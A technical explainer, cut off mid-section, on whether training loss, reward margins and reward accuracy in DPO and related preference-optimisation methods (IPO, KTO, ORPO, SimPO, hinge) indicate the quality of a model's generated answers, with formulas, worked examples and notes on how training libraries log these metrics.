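# Whether training loss and preference margins indicate output quality across alignment methods

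## Losses, reward margins and measures of output quality

Developers of chat assistants start with a language model that has learned to predict text, then train it further so that people prefer its answers. Much of this further training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one chosen by a rater and the other rejected. During training, the software plots several numbers. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The reward margin is the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. These numbers take little extra computation because training already requires most of them, while judging the finished model's answers takes raters, time and money.

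Developers could skip much of the work of judging outputs if a lower loss and a wider reward margin reliably showed which of two models trained on the same data was better. Whether they do depends on what each number measures and on which text, which takes a few formulas to explain.

### From example answers to a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline in three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good example answers and train the model to make them more probable. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer of T tokens, and π_θ for the model in training, which this literature calls the policy. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability per token:

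$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, gives the loss formula as a sum, but TRL logs the average over the tokens included in the loss. Prompt tokens are excluded by default when the dataset separates prompts from answers. A loss of 1.0 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37% (the geometric mean), and a 100-token answer at that loss has a log-probability of −100 nats (natural-log units). The model learns to imitate the answers in the dataset, but the formula doesn't include worse answers, so the model gets no information about what to avoid.

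The second phase supplies that information. Developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, and human labellers pick the better of each two. To turn the picks into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which every answer has a hidden reward r and the chance of winning depends on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

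When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. A reward score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

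A reward model is a second network, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, which developers fit to the labellers' picks. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, its loss is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the actual pick:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the third phase, reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pushes the score up, less a penalty for drifting:

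$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and beta sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

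### Direct preference optimisation and its implicit reward

The method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward answers. With beta at 0.1, one extra point of reward raises an answer's odds against another answer by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer.

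Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. That leaves a loss in which only the policy and the reference model appear:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

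This is the reward-model loss with r̂ in place of the learned score. The ratio inside r̂ compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer y after the prompt x, and its logarithm is the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues call r̂ the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. The reward margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and the log-ratio gap is that difference before it is multiplied by beta. The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint enters only through the reference model in the ratios. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), likens the result to supervised learning because the policy trains directly on the preference data.

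### Where the curves start, and where they ought to stop

On the first step of a normal DPO run, the policy is still identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the margin is 0. The loss is then −log σ(0) = −log ½ = ln 2, or about 0.693, regardless of the data or beta. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, TRL uses the starting policy as the reference model if the user supplies none. A run whose initial loss is far from 0.693 has either a different reference model or a bug.

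The initial DPO loss equals the loss from random guessing, whether the SFT model is excellent or poor. DPO loss therefore measures change relative to a starting point, which limits what a lower loss can mean when two runs started from different models.

For a single pair with margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 1 gives 0.31, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −1 gives 1.31. This conversion does not hold for averages over many pairs. Suppose one model has a margin of 1 on every pair, and another has a margin of 5 on half of them and −1 on the rest. The second model has twice the average margin (2 against 1), but its average loss is higher (0.66 against 0.31) and it gets half the pairs wrong. So the average margin can improve while the average loss gets worse, and a few easy pairs with very large margins can raise the average margin on their own. DPO training partly counteracts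 this because its gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that already have large margins have little further effect on training.

How wide should a margin be? Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the policy that would result from perfect training on the true division of human opinion. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, that policy satisfies

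$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

Taking logs and multiplying by beta shows that the margin should equal log(α/(1−α)). If three in four raters agree, the margin should be log 3, or 1.10. The average loss on such pairs, counting the dissenting quarter of the votes, is then 0.56, the lowest any model can achieve. A model with a margin of 5 on the same pairs would have a loss of about 1.26, much worse than a model that guesses at random. By the method's own standard, then, a wider margin is better only up to a point, which depends on how much raters disagree.

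In practice the training loss keeps falling past that point. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets either have a single rater for each pair or publish only the majority verdict. One answer in each pair is then recorded as the outright winner, which makes the formula's target infinite, so the loss on the training pairs falls as long as the margin grows.

### What the training software logs

The *DPO Trainer* page lists the metrics that TRL records for a preference run. The ones that matter here are these, with all logarithms natural and all values averaged over the pairs in a logging interval:

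| Name in the log | What it is | What TRL computes it from |
|---|---|---|
| loss | −log σ(margin), for standard DPO | policy and reference model, both answers |
| rewards/chosen | implicit reward of the chosen answer | policy and reference model, chosen answer |
| rewards/rejected | implicit reward of the rejected answer | policy and reference model, rejected answer |
| rewards/margins | the first reward minus the second | policy and reference model, both answers |
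| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward | policy and reference model, both answers |
| logps/chosen, logps/rejected | log-probability of each answer | policy alone |
| mean_token_accuracy | how often the policy's top guess for the next token matches the chosen answer | policy alone, chosen answer |

The answers in the last column come from the dataset. During training, they are the training pairs. TRL makes three passes over the data by default, so from the second pass onwards the curves describe pairs the policy has already trained on. Users can add held-out pairs and have the same metrics computed on those, but TRL runs no evaluation unless they change the default setting.

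The word "reward" in metric names such as rewards/chosen misleads people. In a thread headed *DPO* on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported rewards/chosen climbing to 15 and rewards/rejected falling to −35, and asked what the numbers were. A reply explained that they are scaled log-ratios. If the user had kept TRL's default beta of 0.1, the policy had become e¹⁵⁰ times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answers, and e³⁵⁰ times less likely to write the rejected ones. The margin of 50 reflects an enormous change in these probabilities and doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

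Packages may also use the same name for different quantities. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, written for the company's own training service, shows an early log with a loss of 0.6838, a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but that difference is 0.0214, about ten times the printed figure. The loss is consistent with the larger number, since an average margin of 0.0021 could not produce an average loss below 0.692, whereas 0.0214 allows a loss as low as about 0.6825. The software may have applied a beta of 0.1 twice. Whatever the cause, comparing this margin with one from TRL would introduce a tenfold discrepancy unrelated to output quality.

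### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

The accuracy in the log is reward accuracy: does the chosen answer have the higher implicit reward? Chen and colleagues set it against ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. The reference model has no part in this second figure. On one and the same pair the two can disagree:

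| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −53 | −3 |

The log-ratio gap is 5 nats, which at a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The pair is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy, because the policy still gives the rejected answer about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. Training has shifted the policy towards the chosen answer, but not far enough to overcome the reference model's strong preference for the rejected one. The reverse also happens. When the reference model strongly favours the chosen answer and training removes only part of that lead, the pair is wrong by reward accuracy but correct by ranking accuracy.

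In general, the policy's log-odds between the two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the log-ratio gap (here −10 + 5 = −5). This explains a proposition in the paper by Chen and colleagues: if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is 0.6 or less, the policy ranks it correctly too. A loss below 0.693 means a positive gap, and a positive gap cannot reverse a correct ranking. But Chen and colleagues found that reference models rarely rank such pairs well on common preference datasets, even though many had probably trained on the chosen answers, so the first condition is often not met.

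The disagreement is large in real models. Chen and colleagues tested four openly available preference-trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and found ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. With perfect optimisation, the models' median accuracies over a range of betas would have been 93% to 99%. Length explains part of the shortfall, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and chosen answers tend to be longer. Dividing by length raises the four accuracies to 53% or 54%, which is still close to the 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because a deployed model samples its answers from the policy and not from a ratio of two models, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

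### Measuring the answers themselves

Developers measure output quality by having the model respond to prompts and then judging the responses. The most common measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's answer to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues call the human win rate the gold standard, though it is expensive and can change depending on who the raters are. Using a second language model as the judge costs less, but that model has its own biases. Chat benchmarks such as MT-bench use a fixed set of prompts and a model as the judge, so that different laboratories can compare their results.

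A win rate depends on the prompts, the competing models, the judge and the sampling settings. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, had their models answer 433 prompts, including coding and step-by-step reasoning tasks, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and three other models. They reported a win probability, σ(r_v − r_c), rather than a count of wins, where r_v is the reward model's score for the trained model's answer and r_c is its score for the competitor's. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied here to newly generated text. They also fixed the sampling settings, such as a temperature of 0.5, which makes the output less random, because these settings affect how well the same policy writes.

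Benchmarks with fixed answers can be scored without subjective judgment. Shi and colleagues used 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, and scored each output by its word overlap with the reference answer. Other benchmarks, such as MMLU, test knowledge through multiple-choice questions. In some versions, the evaluator only checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model writes nothing. These scores are easy to reproduce, but Chen and colleagues object that they largely fail to capture what people mean by a helpful or harmless answer. A model can improve on these benchmarks while getting worse on measures of helpfulness or harmlessness, or the reverse.

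The training curves describe given answers, while these measures, with that exception, describe generated ones. The chosen answer in the table above has a log-probability of −58 under the policy, which is a probability of roughly 6 in 10²⁶. The rejected answer is more likely, but its probability is still only about 1 in 10²³, so in practice the policy will never generate either. The answers it does generate come from the rest of its distribution, which the DPO loss affects only indirectly, because all answers depend on the same network weights. Improvement on the pairs may well spread to the generated answers, but the loss formula does not guarantee it. In online reinforcement learning, some of the curves do describe the model's own output. In the RLOO method, for example, the model learns from answers that it generates during training, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

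Developers who want to monitor generated answers during a DPO run have to add that measurement themselves. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* lists optional add-ons for TRL that generate answers to evaluation prompts and log them. One also accepts user-written scoring functions. Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback* documents an experimental add-on from version 0.26 of the library. At each evaluation, a judge compares the policy's new answers with the reference model's, in shuffled order, and the add-on records the win rate in the same log as the loss.

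An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* stated that "an increasing trend in the reward margin indicates that the model is improving", a sentence the newer page no longer has. Directly below that claim, the older page showed a sample from the model that its example script trains. Asked what Hugging Face is, the model began the same sentence about a platform for machine-learning resources three times. One answer from a half-billion-parameter model after about three minutes of training proves very little, but a reader would notice the repetition at once, and none of the reward metrics would show it.

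## Why the same number means different things under different methods

A developer can switch from DPO to another preference method, combine several losses or drop the reference model without changing software, and each choice changes what the logged curves measure but not their names. Hugging Face's page for the TRL DPO trainer lists fifteen loss types that users select with one setting, and it gives a single set of metric names for all of them. Its example of a combined loss adds 0.8 of a DPO loss, 0.2 of a classifier loss and the whole of an SFT loss, so the curve labelled "loss" is a weighted sum of three quantities. Twinkle's *DPO Loss*, a page from another training library's documentation, describes a similar setting for the loss type and a second one that drops the reference model.

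One pair of answers is enough to show how far the numbers can diverge:

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Policy, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −42 | −2 | −2.10 |
| Rejected | 40 | −50 | −58 | −8 | −1.45 |

The policy began as a copy of the reference model, so the reference column also gives its starting values. Training lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer by 8, which leaves a log-ratio gap of −2 − (−8) = 6 nats. However, the rejected answer is more probable per token than the chosen one. The SFT loss uses only the chosen answer and rose from 2.00 to 2.10, so by this measure the policy got worse. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, another reinforcement-learning algorithm) have no loss on this pair, because they train on answers that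 the policy generates.

### The effect of beta on DPO loss

At a beta of 0.1, the pair has a margin of 0.6 and a DPO loss of 0.44. At a beta of 0.5, the same model has a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049, about a ninth as large. Both betas are within the typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 given in an older edition of Hugging Face's DPO page.

Two runs that finish at the same loss with different betas have moved their models by very different amounts. A loss of 0.44 means a gap of 1.2 nats at a beta of 0.5, 6 nats at 0.1 and 60 nats at 0.01.

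A higher beta doesn't always lower the loss, because it also magnifies mistakes. Suppose a held-out set has ten pairs, nine with a gap of +6 and one with a gap of −6. The average loss is 0.50 at a beta of 0.1, 0.35 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 1, while reward accuracy stays at 90%. The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when beta is about 0.37. At that beta, the nine correctly ranked pairs have a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% predicted chance that the preferred response wins. The loss therefore depends both on how many pairs the model ranks correctly and on how closely its confidence, which beta scales, matches its accuracy. A developer who trains with several betas and keeps the run with the lowest held-out loss is selecting for both ranking accuracy and that match.

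### IPO has a target gap and several published scales

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to avoid the infinite target that DPO has when all the labels on a pair agree. Even if only 80% of people prefer an answer, they point out, a handful of recorded votes may all go the same way. The best DPO policy on those votes gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the beta. IPO replaces the logarithm with a square. Writing Δ for the log-ratio gap and τ for the setting that does the job of beta, the loss on a pair is

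$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With τ at 0.1, the target is a gap of 5 nats, where the loss is zero, and the loss rises on either side of it. The worked pair's gap is 1 nat above the target, so its loss is 1, and a gap of 4 nats would give the same loss. With τ at 0.5, the target is only 1 nat, and the worked pair has a loss of 25, compared with 1 for the untrained model, even though its DPO loss at a beta of 0.5 is close to zero. An IPO run at that τ would not normally push the gap so far, but a developer who evaluates a DPO model with an IPO loss can easily get a loss this high.

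Published versions also differ in scale. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give the formula above, which starts at 25 when τ is 0.1. Azar and colleagues multiply the square by τ in their conference paper, so the loss starts at 2.5 and the worked pair scores 0.1. Shi and colleagues move τ inside the bracket, as does the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024):

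$$\big(\tau\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

This version has a starting loss of 0.25 and gives the worked pair a loss of 0.01. All three versions have the same best gap, and at a fixed τ they are constant multiples of one another, but the worked pair's loss is 1 in one paper and 0.01 in another. In the unscaled version, the starting loss also falls from 25 to 1 when τ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas in the version that Shi and colleagues use, it is 0.25 for every τ.

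The result also depends on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens. According to the older Hugging Face page, TRL's IPO loss averaged them over the tokens of each answer, while its DPO loss summed them. Averaging turns the log-ratios of the worked pair into −0.1 and −0.2, and the gap into 0.1. At a τ of 0.1, the IPO loss is then 24, barely below the starting value of 25. The target gap is still 5, but now in nats per token, which for two 40-token answers means a total gap of 200 nats. The page attributed the averaging to the IPO paper by Azar and colleagues, but that paper's formulas treat each answer as a single action and have no tokens to average over.

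Chen and colleagues show that a policy can have an IPO loss of zero on a pair and still rank it incorrectly. IPO's target is a fixed distance from the reference model, so if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ), a policy that hits the target exactly still favours that answer. The earlier pair that was right by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy is an example. Its gap was 5 nats, so its IPO loss is zero at a τ of 0.1.

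When raters disagree, the IPO and DPO losses also have their minimums at different policies. If three in four raters agree and the dataset records every vote, DPO's target margin is 1.10, which is a gap of 11 nats at a beta of 0.1. The average IPO loss on the same votes is lowest at a gap of 2.5 nats with τ at 0.1, where the unscaled loss is 18.75. A change to the policy that lowers one loss can therefore raise the other.

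Azar and colleagues demonstrated such a conflict in a small simulation that applied IPO and DPO to the same preferences among four answers. The fourth answer beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time and lost to the third and fourth 75% of the time each. With τ at 0.1, IPO converged on the fourth answer and DPO on the first, because the 99% result dominated DPO's objective. The policies were short lists of probabilities rather than language models, so the simulation can't show how often the two losses conflict in practice.

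### Three versions of the hinge loss

A hinge loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches a threshold and is zero from there on. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) applies it to the policy's own log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds an SFT term. Meng and colleagues write its loss as

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

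where δ is the threshold and λ the weight of the SFT term. The worked policy favours the chosen answer by 16 nats in total. With δ at 1, the hinge part is zero, and it was already zero at the start, when the lead was 10 nats. All that remains is the SFT part, which has risen from 40λ to 42λ. The total loss has got worse even though the policy separates the two answers more widely than before.

Shi and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities per token when training with the hinge loss because this performed better. With averaging, the chosen answer trails by 0.65, and the hinge part is 1.65 instead of 1.75. Their version does use a reference model, because they replaced the SFT term with a penalty on any fall in the chosen answer's probability relative to that model. Before training, this penalty is log(1 + e) times its weight, or 1.31 times the weight.

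TRL's hinge option applies the loss to the DPO margin instead:

$$\max(0,\;1-\beta\Delta)$$

The hinge loss starts at 1 and reaches zero when the gap is 1/β. The worked pair has a gap of 6 nats. At a β of 0.1, its loss is 0.4, and the gap must grow by 4 nats for the loss to reach zero. At a β of 0.5, the threshold is only 2 nats, so the loss is already zero. Above the threshold, the loss stays at zero however large the gap becomes, so two models can both have zero loss when one separates the answers by 10 nats and the other by 100.

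### KTO has a moving zero point

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists' theory of how people value gains and losses) needs no pairs. Each example is one answer with a label, desirable or undesirable. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the loss in a compact form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-h(x,y))\big]$$

The weight w(y) lets developers count desirable and undesirable answers differently. For a desirable answer, h = σ(r̂ − z), where r̂ is the implicit reward from DPO, and for an undesirable one, h = σ(z − r̂). The zero point z is beta times the average KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Before training, r̂ and z are both 0, so h is one half and each answer's loss is half its weight. The loss has no target margin and approaches zero without reaching it.

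Meng and colleagues leave out the constant part of this formula, which makes the starting value −½ for each answer instead of +½. (Their table also prints a plus sign where a minus belongs; taken literally, it would train the model to produce rejected answers.)

The KTO loss for the worked pair also depends on z, which reflects the policy's behaviour across the whole dataset. With equal weights and a beta of 0.1, the two implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.8, and the average loss is 0.43 if z is 0 and rises towards 0.5 as z grows. Two models can therefore give these answers identical probabilities but have different KTO losses if one has drifted further from the reference model on the rest of the dataset.

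KTO also has no margin or reward accuracy unless the data come in pairs. Hugging Face's older page recommends splitting n preference pairs into 2n separate examples for KTO training, which discards the pairing used to compute both.

### ORPO and SimPO without a reference model

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT and preference training into one loss. It takes the average log-probability per token and turns it back into a probability p, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Then it compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the two answers:

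$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{1-p(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{1-p(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

For the worked pair, p is 0.122 for the chosen answer and 0.235 for the rejected one. Since the start of training, the SFT part of the loss has worsened from 2.00 to 2.10, while the odds part has improved from 1.27λ to 1.16λ. With λ at 0.1, the total loss rises from 2.13 to 2.22, and with λ at 1, it falls from 3.27 to 3.26. The same change in the model can therefore look like progress or decline, depending on the λ the developer picked.

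ORPO's loss has no fixed starting value. Developers usually apply ORPO to a model without a separate SFT phase, so the first loss mostly reflects how well that model predicts the chosen text. A steep early fall may come entirely from the model learning to imitate that text.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added a beta to ORPO that multiplies the log-odds, so that they could tune it on the same terms as DPO. They warn that some codebases instead use "beta" for the loss weight λ. For example, the ORPO loss in Twinkle's documentation takes a beta of 0.1, although the published formula has a λ and no beta.

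SimPO (simple preference optimisation) keeps the log-sigmoid of DPO but uses average log-probabilities in place of log-ratios, and subtracts a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper that breaks these methods into components, traces the length normalisation to ORPO and notes that CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) also uses no reference model.

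With beta at 2 and γ at 1, the worked pair has a margin of 2 × (−2.10 + 1.45) = −1.3 and a loss of 2.40. The margin is negative because SimPO gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one. This was also true at the start of training, when the margin was −1.5 and the loss was 2.58, so training has helped a little.

Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability per token because they wanted the training reward to match the quantity that guides generation, and because summed log-probabilities penalise long answers. In their experiments, the chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs after DPO training. But the average corresponds best to decoding methods such as beam search, which use it to compare candidate texts of different lengths. Ordinary sampling draws one token after another, so the probability of a complete answer depends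 on the sum. Under sampling, the policy in the worked example is about nine million times as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one, even though the rejected answer has the higher average.

A loss of 0.693 is the DPO loss before training starts, but in SimPO it is the loss on a pair whose margin has just reached γ. SimPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows past γ, so γ is a softer target than IPO's.

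The betas are also on different scales, because SimPO's multiplies nats per token and DPO's multiplies nats per answer. Meng and colleagues recommend values from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, about twenty times the usual DPO setting. A SimPO beta of 2 gives each nat of total log-probability a weight of 0.1 in a 20-token answer and 0.005 in a 400-token answer.

Even trainers in the same library compute logged rewards differently. *CPO Trainer*, another page of TRL documentation, defines rewards/chosen as beta times the policy's log-probability, with no reference model. For the worked pair at a beta of 0.1, a CPO log would show a chosen reward of −4.2, a rejected reward of −5.8 and a margin of 1.6, while a DPO log shows −0.2, −0.8 and 0.6. The CPO margin was already 1.0 before training.

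The table sets the main properties side by side. The lowest values are for a single pair or answer with one fixed label.

| Method | Reference model | Log-probabilities | SFT term | Loss at start | Lowest loss | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | summed | no | 0.693 | approaches 0 | none |
| IPO | yes | summed; averaged in older TRL | no | 1/(4τ²), 1/(4τ) or 1/4 | 0, at the target | gap of 1/(2τ) |
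| SLiC-HF | no | summed | yes | depends on model and data | approaches 0 | lead of δ |
| Hinge in TRL | yes | summed | no | 1 | 0, past the target | gap of 1/β |
| KTO | yes | summed | no | 0.5 at weight 1 | approaches 0 | none |
| ORPO | no | averaged | yes | depends on model and data | approaches 0 | none |
| SimPO | no | averaged | no | depends on model and data | approaches 0 | margin of γ, soft |

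### Shifts and rescalings of the reward

Preference data leave part of the reward undetermined, which makes it hard to convert all these rewards to a common scale and compare the averages. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a reward can change while still ranking every pair the same.

Adding a constant to the rewards of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities or the best policy under a KL penalty, and the constant can differ between prompts. Suppose DPO gives the chosen and rejected answers rewards of −0.2 and −0.8, and a reward model scores them 5.6 and 5.0. The margin, accuracy and loss are the same, and the chosen rewards differ by 5.8 points only because of the shift. Adding 10 points to both answers' rewards on half the prompts in a dataset would raise the logged average by 5 without changing any margin.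 DPO software reports rewards without the term β log Z(x), which varies by prompt, so a negative value for rewards/chosen does not mean that the answers are bad.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves a loss unchanged only if the loss depends on the difference between two rewards. Gorbatovski and colleagues call such losses pairwise and include DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO among them. Pointwise losses, such as KTO's, score each answer separately. Adding a constant to r̂ while keeping z fixed would change the KTO loss without changing how the answers rank.

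Multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves rankings but changes margins and losses. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by c at a fixed beta is equivalent to dividing beta by c. Two reward models that rank every pair the same way can therefore lead to different policies. If the developer multiplies both the reward and beta by five, the best policy is unchanged, but a margin of 0.6 becomes 3 and the loss on that pair falls from 0.44 to 0.049.

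Scaling the reward by different amounts on different prompts distorts averages further. If two prompts each have a margin of 0.6, multiplying the reward by nine on one of them raises the average margin to 3.0 without changing any ranking. A margin of 3.0 on both prompts would give the same average margin, but the average loss would be 0.049 instead of 0.22.

SimPO has no reference model, but Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that it can be treated as having a uniform one, which gives every possible token the same probability. The average log-probability per token under this reference is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. If the log-probabilities were summed instead, they would not cancel for answers of different lengths, because the longer answer's sum would include more tokens.

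### Conditions for comparing two curves

Comparisons within one method avoid the differences between formulas, but several settings can still move the curves on their own. Two loss or margin curves are like for like only if the runs share:

- Beta, and any other constant in the loss. Raising SimPO's γ from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts the loss on the worked pair from 1.95 to 2.86. TRL's label smoothing, which allows for wrong labels, has a similar effect: at 0.1 it raises the DPO loss from 0.44 to 0.50.
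- The reference model. Suppose a developer measures the same policy against a model that gives the two answers −35 and −55. The log-ratios become −7 and −3, the gap becomes −4, and the pair counts as wrong.
- The pairs, including their labels. If nine in ten raters agree on every pair and the dataset records all votes, the lowest achievable average DPO loss is 0.33, against 0.56 for three in four. A run on clearer preferences can reach a lower loss with a worse model.
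- Length handling, which covers summing or averaging and also the point at which the software cuts off long answers.
- The version of the formula, since IPO's loss on one pair can be 1, 0.1 or 0.01.

The reference model can also change during a run. Hugging Face's older page describes an option that periodically mixes the policy's weights into the reference model. If the software copied the weights over completely, the margin would return to 0 and the DPO loss to 0.693 at that step, even though the policy hadn't changed. The chart would look as if the model had suddenly lost everything it had learned during the run.

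### Measurements that share a unit

When the runs differ in method, an evaluator can ignore the training logs and measure the finished models again. The evaluator runs every model on the same held-out pairs and records the total log-probability and token count of each answer. This works for any model, whatever its training loss was. SimPO training uses no reference model, but the evaluator can still compare a SimPO model with the SFT model it started from.

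Three quantities then have the same meaning for every model. The log-ratio gap against a common reference model is measured in nats, with no beta applied. Ranking accuracy is a percentage, as long as the evaluator states whether it uses totals or averages, since the worked pair is ranked correctly under one and incorrectly under the other. KL divergence is also measured in nats, but the evaluator can't estimate it from the fixed pairs alone and has to sample answers from each model, then average the difference between their log-probabilities under that model and under the reference model.

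Shi and colleagues trained with DPO and IPO on summed log-probabilities and with the hinge loss on averaged ones. They evaluated all three methods by the answers' average log-probability per token on the same validation pairs, without a reference model. This made their evaluation curves comparable across methods, unlike the training losses.

Measurements in the same unit can still fail to indicate output quality. A gap of 6 nats can arise because the chosen answer lost 2 nats and the rejected one lost 8, as in the worked pair, or because the chosen answer gained 6 and the rejected one stayed put. The two resulting policies may write quite different answers to the same prompt. KL divergence measures only how much a model has changed, so a model that has become more helpful can have the same value as one that has become repetitive. Ranking accuracy covers only two given answers out of the enormous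 number that the model might write. When Shi and colleagues compared their common measurements with win probability, the runs with the largest differences between chosen and rejected answers often did not write the best answers.

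## The case for reading training curves as evidence of quality

Developers have good reason to expect better answers as DPO loss falls. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the same objective that reinforcement learning optimises, and under ideal conditions both methods have the same solution. In that case, the loss measures how far the policy is from that solution.

### The shared optimum

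Suppose a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, and let q = σ(m) be the share implied by the policy's margin m. Averaged over all the votes, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

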